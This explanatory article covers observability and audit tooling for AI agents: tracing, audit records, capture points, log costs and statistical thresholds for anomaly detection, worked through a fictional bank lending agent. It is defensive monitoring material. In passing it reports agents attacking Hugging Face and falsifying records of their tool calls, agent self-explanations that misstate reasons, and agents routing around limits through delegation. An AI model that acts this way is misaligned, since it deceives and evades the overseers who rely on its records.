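# Anomaly detection and compliance export in observability tools for AI agents

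## What these tools do and the terms they use

Observability tools for AI agents record what an agent does while it works, compare the record with the agent's usual behaviour, and notify someone when the two differ. Most also keep the records, and some can package them for an auditor or a regulator. These tools grew out of the monitoring software that companies run for websites and databases, which engineers use to find out why a server is slow or down. An agent can refund a customer, send an email or refuse a loan, so people outside the engineering team may also want to know how it happened.

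An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as databases, email or payment systems. The model reads the user's request, calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next step, repeating this process until it stops. A tool call is a single request to an outside program, together with its arguments and result.

A bank's lending agent will serve as the example. The bank is fictional, and so are all its figures. The agent runs 10,000 sessions a day, a session being one run of an agent on one task, from the request to the end; the task here is one loan application. It has four tools:

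- `read_application` fetches what an applicant submitted.
- `pull_credit_report` gets a report from a credit bureau.
- `score_applicant` runs the bank's scoring model.
- `send_decision` delivers the answer.

A session takes 8 tool calls on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 2. The agent has only four tools, so it often uses some more than once. For example, a couple's joint application takes two reads, two credit reports, two scores and one decision, or 7 calls in total.

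### Sessions, traces and spans

A trace is the recorded steps of a session, and a span is one timed step in it. Both are standard terms in OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for the traces, logs and measurements (telemetry) that a running system sends to a monitoring tool. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, start time, end time, status, its own identifier and its trace's identifier. A span inside another also carries the outer span's identifier as its "parent". The root span covers the whole operation and has no parent. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the full tree of steps, even when the spans come from different machines.

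Agent runs fit this scheme well. *A²E* (2026), which describes an engine for auditing agents, puts the whole run at the top of the tree and the model and tool calls beneath it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide common names for these steps, but they are still in "Development" status and may change.

If the lending agent makes one model call before each tool call and a last one to finish, an average trace has 18 spans (8 for tool calls, 9 for model calls and a root), and the bank collects about 180,000 spans a day. This is a small agent, since *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) puts a typical run at tens to a few hundred spans.

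Tools define "session" differently, which can distort per-session statistics. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) uses the word for one full task run, as above. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, uses one identifier to group all the traces of a conversation or session, so a session can hold several traces. If an applicant returns the next day with a follow-up question, there are two sessions under the first definition but there may be only one under the second, so the average number of tool calls per session can change even though the agent's behavior hasn't.

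### Why an agent is harder to monitor than ordinary software

A conventional payment program takes the same branch every time it gets the same input in the same state, so an engineer can write down the path it should take and treat any departure as a fault. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* describes an agent's execution as a distribution over possible behaviours, which means an engineer can't write down a single path for it.

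Some of the variation comes from sampling, because the model normally draws each next word at random from a weighted set of options. Turning off this randomness reduces the variation less than one might expect. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that tools can return different results from one run to the next, and that a small early difference can lead the agent to take different steps later. Floating-point rounding and hardware differences can also change the agent's behaviour, even when the history is identical.

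*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary between runs of the same task. Each of six models ran 19 office-style tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in all. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so the variation came from the models. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. The average similarity was 0.87, which is roughly one differing call in a session of 8. Arguments were less consistent, scoring 0.69 on a measure of shared values, and the final text matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

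Those models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among them) are old by now, but newer ones still have the problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times with sampling randomness at zero wherever the model allowed it. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, which the paper notes complicates compliance auditing. At the bank, two correct sessions on identical applications can therefore leave different traces, and a tool that flagged every difference would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

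Some differences between runs do matter, and Yagubyan's results partly show which. When a model's runs on a task used closely similar tool sequences, 90.2% of them were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequences varied more. Differences in tool arguments had no detectable relation to success, and Yagubyan calls them benign. That probably doesn't hold for lending. Searching a contact list for "Alice" or "alice" finds the same person, but a missing digit in a loan amount changes the size of the loan.

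Agents can also fail without any error appearing. Conventional monitoring looks for crashes, slow responses and failure codes. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that HTTP 200, the web's code for a successful request, is no evidence of a correct result, and that an outdated record at step 3 may not show up as a failure until step 18. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of failures that can happen even when every call succeeds. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to keep an appointment until a new one is certain, but the agent cancels the old one first and then finds no free slot. In the second, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it.

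This also limits Yagubyan's proposed shortcut, which is to check only the first two tool calls because 60% of first divergences between runs occur there. A first divergence is not the same as a fault, and in the lending agent the check would never reach `send_decision`.

### From record to export

The data pass through five stages, and different people rely on each.

1. Record. Code in or around the agent emits a span for each step. Engineers are the main readers: when an applicant gets a wrong answer, they open the trace and look for the step that caused it.
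2. Compare. The tool estimates a baseline, a description of the agent's normal behaviour, from past sessions and measures new ones against it. Guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, suggests collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent first. Engineers usually maintain the baseline, and security staff draw on it when they look for misuse.
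3. Alert. An alert is a notice that a person or a program must act on. AWS would send performance problems to an automated investigation, odd behaviour to a human reviewer and anything relevant to security straight to escalation.
4. Store. Some records go into an audit log, which exists so that someone else can later establish who or what did which action, when and on whose authority. Compliance staff decide what belongs there and for how long.
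5. Export. Compliance staff select a set of records, document it and hand it to an auditor, a regulator or a long-term archive. The auditor may never log in to the tool itself.

The timing of the third stage can determine whether monitoring prevents anything. Wang and colleagues built 32 small tasks, such as refunds and configuration changes, ran each three times, and planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs. Repairing the result after the run had ended raised the share of correct final results from 25% to 99%, but the share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50% because the unsafe operations had already happened. When a detector could interrupt the run partway, that share rose to 87.5%. The detector caught all 72 faulty runs and stopped none of the clean ones, though such accuracy should not be expected outside a controlled test with planted faults. The point about timing still seems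 right, and it matters for the bank because `send_decision` cannot be undone.

### What "governance-focused" adds

Debugging tools often don't keep the records an auditor needs, because their job is done once an engineer has found the fault. They can keep only failures, discard traces after two weeks and let any engineer delete them. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists logging only errors as a common mistake, because nobody can reconstruct the full sequence of events from errors alone. In the lending case, an error-only log would omit the sessions an auditor cares about most, which are ordinary refusals that ran without error.

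A governance-focused tool adds a record of who approved the agent, its tools and each later change. AWS's *Focus area 4* recommends governance boards that review agent policies, approve new capabilities and oversee incident response. The tool also checks actions against written policy, not only against the agent's usual behavior. IBM, announcing features it had not yet released, gave the example of a procurement agent that tries to approve a vendor contract outside its scope.

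Companies also have to choose how long to keep logs. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs and one to seven years for compliance logs, depending on the rules that apply. Outsiders need to be able to trust these records, but they have no particular reason to believe a company's assurance that nobody edited them. This creates demand for tamper-evident storage, which can reveal later changes to a record but not prevent them.

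Several kinds of product offer these functions. Cloud platforms such as AWS and Microsoft Azure include tracing and dashboards for the agents that run on them. Security monitoring suites look for misuse. Microsoft Sentinel does this by combining logs and traces, and AWS GuardDuty looks for unusual patterns of calls to AWS services. AI governance suites such as IBM's watsonx.governance keep risk records and approvals alongside the monitoring data. Open-source tracers such as Langfuse and Arize Phoenix began more as engineering tools. Agent Security Index's directory page *Agent audit & observability* listed 13 tracing and logging tools in November 2026, ten of them with an open-source edition. Acquisitions are shifting the boundaries between these categories. Dynatrace, a monitoring vendor, completed its purchase of Arize in October 2026, and the security company CrowdStrike announced a month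 later that it would buy Fiddler, which the directory also lists.

### Anomalies, violations and harm

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from the baseline by more than a set amount. A violation is behaviour that breaks a stated rule. Harm is damage to someone, such as lost money, exposed data or a loan refused to a creditworthy borrower. The three often occur together, but each can occur without the other two.

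Suppose five business partners apply for a loan together. The agent reads five forms, pulls five credit reports, computes five scores and sends one decision. That is 16 tool calls, four standard deviations above the average. Almost any detector would flag it, even though the agent has broken no rule and the decision is sound.

Now suppose the bank requires the agent to read the application, which contains the applicant's consent, before it pulls a credit report. In a third of sessions the agent does these in the opposite order. Every one of those applicants had in fact consented, so nobody is worse off. It is a violation all the same, and the baseline will not reveal it, because the baseline comes from past sessions in which the agent did exactly this. *A fault that is common enough becomes part of normal behaviour.*

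An agent can also cause harm without behaving unusually or breaking a rule. Suppose a credit bureau has confused an applicant's file with that of someone of the same name who defaulted. The agent makes its 8 calls in the usual order, follows every rule, and refuses a good borrower. The trace contains nothing unusual, and the bank may learn of the mistake only when the applicant complains.

Researchers use "anomaly" in different senses, so published results need to be read with care. Wang and colleagues mean any event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. The reimbursed sightseeing tour is an anomaly by this definition, even though its trace looks entirely normal. A tool's detection rate for such failures is weak evidence of how well it detects departures from a baseline, and vice versa.

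Rabanser and colleagues do separate rule-breaking from its consequences. They measure how often an agent violates a constraint and, among the violating runs only, how severe the worst violation was, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. Their safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

The namesake's victim would not count in this score because there was no violation to grade. The average can also mislead about the violations it does count. If the lending agent commits 200 low-severity violations in a day's 10,000 sessions, it scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.995. With 20 high-severity violations in the same number of sessions, it scores 1 − 0.002 × 1 = 0.998. The second day scores higher, though most banks would prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because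 averages can hide rare disasters.

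## What gets recorded when an agent works

A monitoring tool can detect only what its records contain, and the lending cases above need different records. The names and order of the tool calls are enough to find the consent violation. Finding the mix-up between two people with the same name requires comparing the credit report with the application. An auditor who asks who allowed the agent to refuse loans on its own needs a record of that permission, which neither the tool calls nor the documents contain.

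### Five places to capture a record

Most tracing starts inside the agent framework, the library that runs the loop of model and tool calls. Code there can record the prompt, the model's reply, each tool's arguments and result, and the order of the steps. It cannot record what happens inside a tool, and it misses tools that a developer's own code calls without tracing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends adding spans by hand for tool calls that automatic tracing does not cover.

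A hook is code that the agent's software runs at a fixed moment, such as just before or after a tool call. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, uses hooks to write one event with the call's arguments and another with its result, both under the same identifier. If `send_decision` crashes halfway, the first event has no matching result, and the bank knows to check whether a letter went out. A hook can also refuse a call before it runs. However, the hook is part of the agent's software, so a session that starts without it records no events and gives no warning.

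A gateway or proxy sits on the network path between the agent and the models or tools it calls, and copies what passes through. The bank can put one proxy in front of agents built with different frameworks without changing their code. The proxy doesn't record calls that take another route or steps that cause no network traffic, such as calculating a debt ratio in the agent's own program. It also has to group calls by session, which is hard unless each request carries an identifier.

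The operating system can log the programs an agent starts, the files it opens and the network addresses it contacts, whatever framework the agent uses. If someone alters the code behind `pull_credit_report` so that it also sends a copy of every report to an outside server, the framework still records a successful tool call and the agent's stated, genuine intention to fetch a credit report. The operating system's log also contains the outside server's address, which appears in no span. Because the traffic is usually encrypted, the log records its addresses, times and sizes, but not which applicant the agent was working on or why. Engineers have to match this log with the framework's spans by process number and time before they can tell that an action had no stated intention behind it.

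Finally, the systems the agent acts on keep their own logs. The bank's mail server records every letter it sends, regardless of which program requested it, and the credit bureau records each report it releases. These logs are usually the best evidence of an action's effects, because they come from machines outside the agent's control. They don't record the reasons for an action, and they often record little about who or what took it. If every program at the bank uses the mail server through one shared account, the log shows the same account name for every letter.

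A missing record is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Kainan and Hershman point out that each capture method covers only the calls that reach it, and they would treat an absent session as a failed check. He and Yu (2026) explain in *Agent-Native Telemetry* that digital signatures protect the records a collector has accepted but cannot reveal an event that no program recorded.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

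Three kinds of span in OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover most of what the lending agent does:

- `invoke_agent` covers a run of the agent. It can carry the agent's identifier, name and version, a conversation identifier, the model requested, the model that actually answered, and the number of tokens (word fragments) going in and out.
- `chat` covers one model call. The instructions, the messages sent to the model and its reply are optional.
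- `execute_tool` covers one tool call, with the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are optional.

The conventions attach a requirement level to each attribute. On a tool span, OpenTelemetry always requires only the operation name. It recommends the tool's name, and it makes the arguments and result "opt-in", so tracing code leaves them out unless the company switches them on. Here is the span for one refusal by the lending agent, with the arguments switched on:

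```json
{
  "name": "execute_tool send_decision",
  "kind": "INTERNAL",
  "trace_id": "9f3c1a7be2d04865b1c7a90e4d5f2836",
  "span_id": "4be19c07a2d8f563",
  "parent_span_id": "c07d52e1988ab34f",
  "start_time": "2026-10-05T10:42:07.310Z",
  "end_time": "2026-10-05T10:42:07.655Z",
  "status": "Unset",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "send_decision",
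    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_08",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
      "application_id": "A-20417",
      "decision": "refuse"
    }
  }
}
```

The parent here is the `invoke_agent` span at the root of the trace. The default status, "Unset", means only that no program reported an error. The default settings leave out the arguments, so the bank can tell that a decision was sent at 10:42 but not which application it concerned or whether the application was approved.

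OpenTelemetry gives several reasons for leaving content out by default. Prompts and replies are often large, which raises storage costs, and they may contain personal data that the law protects. Engineers who need to know how long a call took also should not necessarily be able to read an applicant's credit history. A company that wants the content can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release, or keep it in a separate store and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for live systems with sensitive data because it can have its own access controls. The specification still lists a common format for those references as future work, so an auditor may need the company's own documentation to follow them.

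The conventions are also still changing. They have moved to a separate repository, according to a notice at their old address (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in all five releases from 1.37 to 1.41, starting with the replacement of the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` in 1.37.

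OpenTelemetry has renamed some fields, but it tells the makers of existing tracing libraries to keep the old names until a user opts in to the new ones. Two agents at the same bank may therefore record the same thing under different names, and a search for `gen_ai.system` would miss one of them without producing an error. Compliance logs may have to last for years, so it makes sense to store the version of the naming conventions with each trace.

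### Linking an action to a person

The span above identifies a tool and an application, but no person. An auditor would want at least six more facts, and existing formats cover some better than others.

| Field | Lending example | Agent and tool spans in OpenTelemetry | Records proposed by Kainan and Hershman |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The loan officer who opened the case | No field | `owner`, the accountable user |
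| Agent identity | Lending agent, version 3.2 | Identifier, name, version | Identifier, name, version (optional) |
| Delegated authority | May refuse loans up to 20,000 euros until 31 December | No field | No field |
| Model version | The exact model that answered | Model requested, model that answered | Model requested, model that answered (optional) |
| Policy version | Credit policy of 1 September | No field | Policy document, with a digital fingerprint (optional) |
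| Approval | The manager who confirmed the refusal | No field | `reviewers` (optional) |

Where a format has no field, a company can add its own attributes. It has to fill them in when the agent acts, since some are hard to recover later. If the bank replaces its credit policy in October and a September span has no policy version, no one can tell from the span which text the agent was following. The exact model can also be hard to recover. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the model that responded is `gpt-4-0613`. A vendor can put a newer model behind the short name, so a record of the request alone may not identify which model made the decision.

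A field meant for a person's name can also hold a team mailbox. Kainan and Hershman describe a design, with no results from running it, and fill in their form for four kinds of work. The owner is a named employee for the two coding jobs and a team mailbox for code review and customer support. Only the job with a developer in the loop has a reviewer. The lending agent most resembles the customer support case. If the bank filled in the form the same way, an auditor would learn which team ran the agent but not who was responsible for the refusal.

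### When one agent hands work to another

Even a bank that fills in every field can lose the link at a hand-off. Suppose the lending agent passes some of its work to a second agent that checks documents:

1. A loan officer opens a case. The lending agent's trace, T1, contains her name.
2. The lending agent sends the applicant's documents to the checking agent but leaves out the identifier of T1.
3. The checking agent starts a new trace, T2, and records the lending agent's account as its user.
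4. The checking agent pulls another credit report, and the bureau logs the checking agent as the requester.

The applicant later complains about the extra report. An auditor can trace the report from the bureau's log to T2 and then to the lending agent's account, but that account ran 10,000 sessions that day. Matching by time narrows the search, but if the sessions are spread evenly over 24 hours, about seven start every minute, so even a match to the right minute leaves several loan officers who might have opened the case.

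Siddharth, Garai and colleagues describe a system they built at IBM in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026). Five of its agents each record their model and tool calls in a separate log, so following a request from one agent to the next requires joining the logs. The paper suggests passing the trace identifiers along with the messages between agents, which would put all the steps in one tree.

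Agents also need consistent names for the joined trace to make sense. Honeycomb advises having the calling agent emit the `invoke_agent` span and the called agent put its own name on every span it then emits. Spans without an agent name appear as "Unknown" in Honeycomb's timeline.

A joined trace would show that the checking agent was working on the loan officer's case, but not that she had the right to order another credit report or that the lending agent could pass that right on. To establish this, the bank would have to record at each hand-off who granted the permission, which actions it covers and when it expires. The checking agent's permission should also be no wider than the lending agent's, or an agent could get around a limit by asking another agent to act for it.

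### Which records a diagnosis needs

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested which parts of a trace are needed to find where a failure began. They generated 312 traces of small workflows that update a ticket, a document or an order, and planted a fault in 216 of them. In each faulty trace, one step selects a valid reference to the wrong record. Later steps follow the reference and update that record without error, and only a final check finds the mistake. The equivalent at the bank would be an agent that selects application A-20471 instead of A-20417 and then processes it without error.

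Zhu and Pu gave the traces to five language models and asked whether a fault had occurred and at which step it began. With the full trace, all five detected faults almost perfectly. Qwen 3.7 Max named the right step least often, in 33.8% of faulty traces, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did so most often, each in 97.2%.

The researchers then cut the traces down to the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry. The F1 score for detection, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 99.5% or higher. But no model identified the right step in more than 0.5% of faulty traces. In 99% of cases, the models picked the step where the damage appeared.

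To find out which missing fields were responsible, Zhu and Pu sorted the contents of a trace into seven groups and removed them one at a time from 216 of the traces. The table gives the results for six of the groups.

| Group removed | What it contains | Faults traced to the right step (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.3–100% |
| Decision content | The reference that the agent selected | 0% |
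| Provenance | Which record each reference points to, and retrieved documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Verifier evidence | The expected and actual target | 39.6–99.3% |
| Final status | Error codes and messages | 41.0–100% |
| Links between steps | Parent spans and other dependencies | 56.2–100% |
| Tool and state data | Arguments, results and memory operations | 81.2–100% |

The remaining group is identity, meaning which agent or tool acted. Its effect is clearest in a reduced trace that keeps only identity, decision content, provenance and verifier evidence. The models located 86.1% to 100% of faults with that trace, but 5.6% to 61.8% when identity was also left out.

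The score of zero without decision content is partly a result of the study's design. Zhu and Pu made their faulty traces in pairs that differ only in where the fault began. Removing the decision content makes the two traces in a pair identical, so no reader could do better than guess between them. The models did worse than guessing because they nearly always chose a later step, where the wrong reference took effect. Four of the five models did at least as well without the tool and state data as with it, perhaps because those details led them to choose later steps.

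A company that lets a model write its incident reports may get one that names an origin the evidence doesn't establish. Zhu and Pu gave models traces that fitted two different origins equally well and told them to decline to answer when the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first cut the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5 and 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it stayed at 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. The instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more often when the trace did contain the answer (34.0% of the time, up from 24.3%).

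The main benchmark is synthetic and covers one family of faults, so its percentages won't carry over to a real bank. When Zhu and Pu tried 218 public traces of naturally occurring failures, the models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of them with full content, and in none with the content redacted. Full content helped here too, but it usually wasn't enough. The OpenTelemetry version in the experiment was also conservative, because it included only fields with a direct generic match. A company can record more by switching on the optional content or adding attributes. For the lending agent, it would be useful to record the application number behind each credit request and the step that supplied it.

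### The agent's own account

An agent can usually explain what it did, and the explanation is often convenient to store, but it is weak evidence because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. The lending agent might write that it refused an applicant for low income when `score_applicant` had returned a poor score because of an old default. Someone who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

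Logs of tool calls are better, provided that the agent cannot write to them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, found small-scale false records of tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. This shows that a transcript can be false even when it looks like a machine's record of events. Because the transcripts came from one unusual incident, the figure does not estimate how often a business agent's log is wrong.

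Kainan and Hershman would keep both the log store and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools. Even then, they note, a valid signature does not make the record true. The bank can also check the records by comparing those from different capture points. If the traces for one day contain 10,000 `send_decision` calls and the mail server sent 10,012 decision letters, someone should look at the other 12. They may be retries, letters from just before midnight, or decisions that no trace contains. Equal totals would be some reassurance, but a missing letter and an extra one would cancel out, so matching records by application number is safer.

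### What full logging costs and what sampling loses

According to He and Yu, taking in cloud logs usually costs $0.10 to $0.50 per gigabyte, and each search on Amazon's service costs another $0.005 per gigabyte. Long-term storage and indexing can add to the cost.

The bill depends heavily on how the company records prompts. A model normally receives the whole history of the session at every call, so a tool that stores the full input on every span stores the early steps again and again. If each step adds an amount of text $c$, then $n$ model calls store

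$$c + 2c + \dots + nc = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,c.$$

The lending agent averages 9 model calls per session, so it stores $45c$, five times as much as if it stored each piece of text once. Assuming 4 kilobytes of text per step, that is 180 kilobytes per session and 1.8 gigabytes a day, or about 90 cents a day at the top price. An agent with 100 model calls per session would store $5{,}050c$, which at the same 10,000 sessions a day is about 200 gigabytes and costs about $100 a day, or $37,000 a year. The bank has no financial reason to discard anything, but a company with many long-running agents might. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it from the spans would remove most of the repetition.

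The other way to save money is sampling, or keeping only some of the traces. Many tools decide which to keep at the start of a session. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that tracing code should supply early because they can affect that choice, including the operation, the model and the server address, but a tool can't tell from these how the session will end. A tool can also wait until the session ends and keep the traces with errors or long delays, but it then has to hold every trace until that point, and it may lose ordinary refusals just as an error-only log does.

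A random sample is good enough for averages but much less reliable for rare events. If the bank keeps 10% of its sessions, it has 1,000 a day, and the standard error of the average number of tool calls is $2/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.06 calls. If 20 sessions in a day contain a serious violation, the sample will include two of them on average, but there is a $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, chance that it includes none. Any particular session, such as the one behind an applicant's complaint, has a 90% chance of being discarded. If the lending agent and the checking agent each keep a random 10% independently, the bank will have both halves of only 1% of the sessions handed off between them.

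The bank could sample its detailed debugging traces and still keep a short record of every `send_decision` call, with the fields that identify the people, the model and the policy. At 2 kilobytes each, 10,000 records a day take up 20 megabytes. The applicants' documents can go into the separate content store, and OpenTelemetry recommends running the code that uploads content even for spans that the sampler drops. The reference to a document may be lost when its span is dropped, so the bank should also store the reference in the decision record.

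## Baselines and thresholds for numerical measures

A full trace is too long to compare directly with thousands of others, so tools usually start by reducing each session to a few numbers. Five measures are common, and a tool can calculate each one per session or per hour.

| Measure | Per session | Per hour | A harmless reason for a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Calls for one application | Calls by all sessions together | Several applicants on one loan |
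| Tokens | Text the model read and wrote | Total text, which drives the bill | Long bank statements |
| Errors | Failed calls | Share of calls that fail | An outage at the credit bureau |
| Data volume | Credit files opened | Credit files opened by all sessions | A marketing campaign |
| Escalations | Whether the agent passed the case to a person | Share of cases passed on | A new rule for large loans |

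The right measures depend on the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests measuring outbound emails for a customer-support agent and commands executed for a coding agent, and warns that generic thresholds lead to false alarms or missed detections. Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* includes calls outside an agent's normal hours and queries to data sources it has never used. New data sources can be detected without statistics by checking each query against a list of the sources used so far.

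Whether the tool counts calls or operations also matters. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failures in search agents, counts a search with three queries as one tool call but three operations. If `pull_credit_report` accepted a list of names, the lending agent could pull 50 reports in one call, and its number of tool calls would still look normal.

### The z-score and its false alarms

The z-score is the distance of a value $x$ from the baseline average $\mu$, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

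$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A lending session with 15 tool calls has $z = (15 - 8)/2 = 3.5$. A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations ("3 sigma") from the average, so it flags this session. An engineer who opens the trace might find that the agent was processing a couple's application and pulled each person's credit report five times (the 15 calls being 2 reads, 10 credit reports, 2 scores and 1 decision).

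The five business partners from earlier, with 16 calls, score even higher although nothing is wrong. An application with $n$ applicants needs $3n + 1$ calls if the agent repeats nothing. The bank can correct for this by subtracting that number and computing the baseline from the extra calls alone. The partners then have 0 extra calls and the couple has 8.

The 3-sigma threshold is arbitrary. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, leaves it to the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal. The choice of threshold determines the number of false alarms. If the number of tool calls per session follows a normal distribution, 0.27% of harmless sessions fall outside 3 sigma, which is about 27 of the bank's 10,000 sessions a day. Checking them at ten minutes each takes four and a half hours.

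The workload grows quickly with the number of measures. If the bank applies the rule to 20 independent measures, the share of harmless sessions that trip at least one is

$$1 - 0.9973^{20} \approx 0.053,$$

or about 530 sessions a day. That's 88 hours of checking, enough for eleven full-time employees. Real measures overlap (a session with many tool calls usually has many tokens too), so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 27.

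The bank could divide the 0.27% among the 20 measures by moving each threshold out to about 3.8 sigma. This keeps the total at or below 27 a day however the measures are related, but it misses the session with 15 calls, which is at 3.5 sigma. Adding a measure that rarely reveals anything therefore makes the others less sensitive. How many of the flagged sessions are bad depends on how rare bad sessions are, which the z-score doesn't take into account.

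### Skewed measures

These figures are for a normal distribution, which token counts don't follow. Each model call includes the session's whole history, so total tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of calls. A session with 18 calls processes nearly four times as many tokens as one with 9. Even if the number of calls per session is spread symmetrically, token counts are skewed, with a long tail of sessions with high token counts.

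Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found such a tail in coding agents. They ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. The largest run of a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, but the gap could reach a factor of 30. A lending agent would use far fewer tokens than these coding agents, but the distribution probably has a similar shape, because that shape comes from resending the history.

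Suppose the lending agent's median session uses 33,000 tokens and the natural logarithm of the token count is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8. The average is then about 45,000 tokens and the standard deviation about 43,000. A 3-sigma rule on the raw counts flags sessions above 174,000 tokens, which is about 1.9% of the harmless ones, or 190 a day instead of 27. The lower limit is negative, so the rule can't flag a session that used too few tokens, for example because the agent skipped the applicant's documents.

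Taking logarithms fixes both problems. On the log scale, the 3-sigma limits correspond to about 3,000 and 360,000 tokens, and the rule is back to 27 false alarms a day. This works only if the logarithms are close to normal, which the bank can check by plotting them. Zero has no logarithm, so the method doesn't suit error counts.

Outliers also distort the average and standard deviation used to detect them. Say a new agent has run ten sessions with 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 60 tool calls, and the last session got stuck in a loop. The average is 13.2 and the standard deviation is 16.5, so the looping session has a z-score of only 2.8. It couldn't reach 3 even with a million calls, because the largest possible z-score among $n$ values is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2.85 for ten values.

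The usual remedy replaces the average with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median:

$$z_{\text{mod}} = \frac{0.6745\,(x - \text{median})}{\text{MAD}}.$$

The factor 0.6745 makes the result match an ordinary z-score when the data are normally distributed. Iglewicz and Hoaglin, in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, recommend flagging values with scores beyond 3.5. In the example, the median is 8 and the MAD is 1, so the looping session scores 35.

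The MAD doesn't correct for skew, however. Applied to the raw token counts above, the 3.5 rule would flag about 5.5% of harmless sessions, or 550 a day, which is more than the ordinary z-score would flag. The long tail has little effect on the median and the MAD, so the sessions in it look extreme. The bank should take logarithms of the counts first, then use the median and MAD of the results. The MAD also fails when more than half of the sessions share one value. For example, if most sessions have no errors, the MAD of the error count is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

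Quantile thresholds require no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The bank sorts the baseline sessions by token count and sets the threshold at the value that only 0.1% of them exceed. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) similarly takes the highest anomaly score from each healthy run and picks the quantile of those scores that matches the share of false alarms he is willing to accept. Estimating such a high quantile as the bank's takes a lot of data. Its two weeks of lending sessions number 140,000, so 140 of them lie above the threshold, which is enough to estimate it fairly well. With 500 sessions, a 0.1% threshold would depend on the single largest value.

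### Bands that follow the clock

Activity also depends on the time of day. Suppose the lending agent usually makes 7,200 tool calls between 10 and 11 a.m. and 480 between 3 and 4 a.m. If it makes 2,400 between 3 and 4 a.m. one night, that is five times the usual number for that hour, but a single threshold for the whole day would miss it because the hourly average across the day is about 3,300.

The lecture notes *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* recommend a separate z-score for each seasonal group, which here could mean each hour of the week. But two weeks of data contain only two observations for each hour of the week, too few to estimate the spread reliably. Commercial tools therefore fit one model to the whole series.

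According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, Amazon's cloud monitoring service, CloudWatch, fits a model to up to two weeks of a measure's history, including its trend and its hourly, daily and weekly patterns. The model predicts a band of expected values, and an alarm can go off when the actual value leaves the band. The user sets the band's width, which is two standard deviations by default. CloudWatch keeps retraining the model, and users can exclude periods such as a software release from the training data.

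The band may be wrong during the bank's month-end rush every month, because a two-week history may contain no month-end and the model doesn't check for monthly patterns.

AWS also documents a simpler band that users can write as a query. It extends three standard deviations above and below the median, with both calculated over the last 60 minutes. This band needs no training, but it doesn't account for the time of day. When the bank opens, the band is still based on the quiet hour before, so normal morning activity can look like an anomaly.

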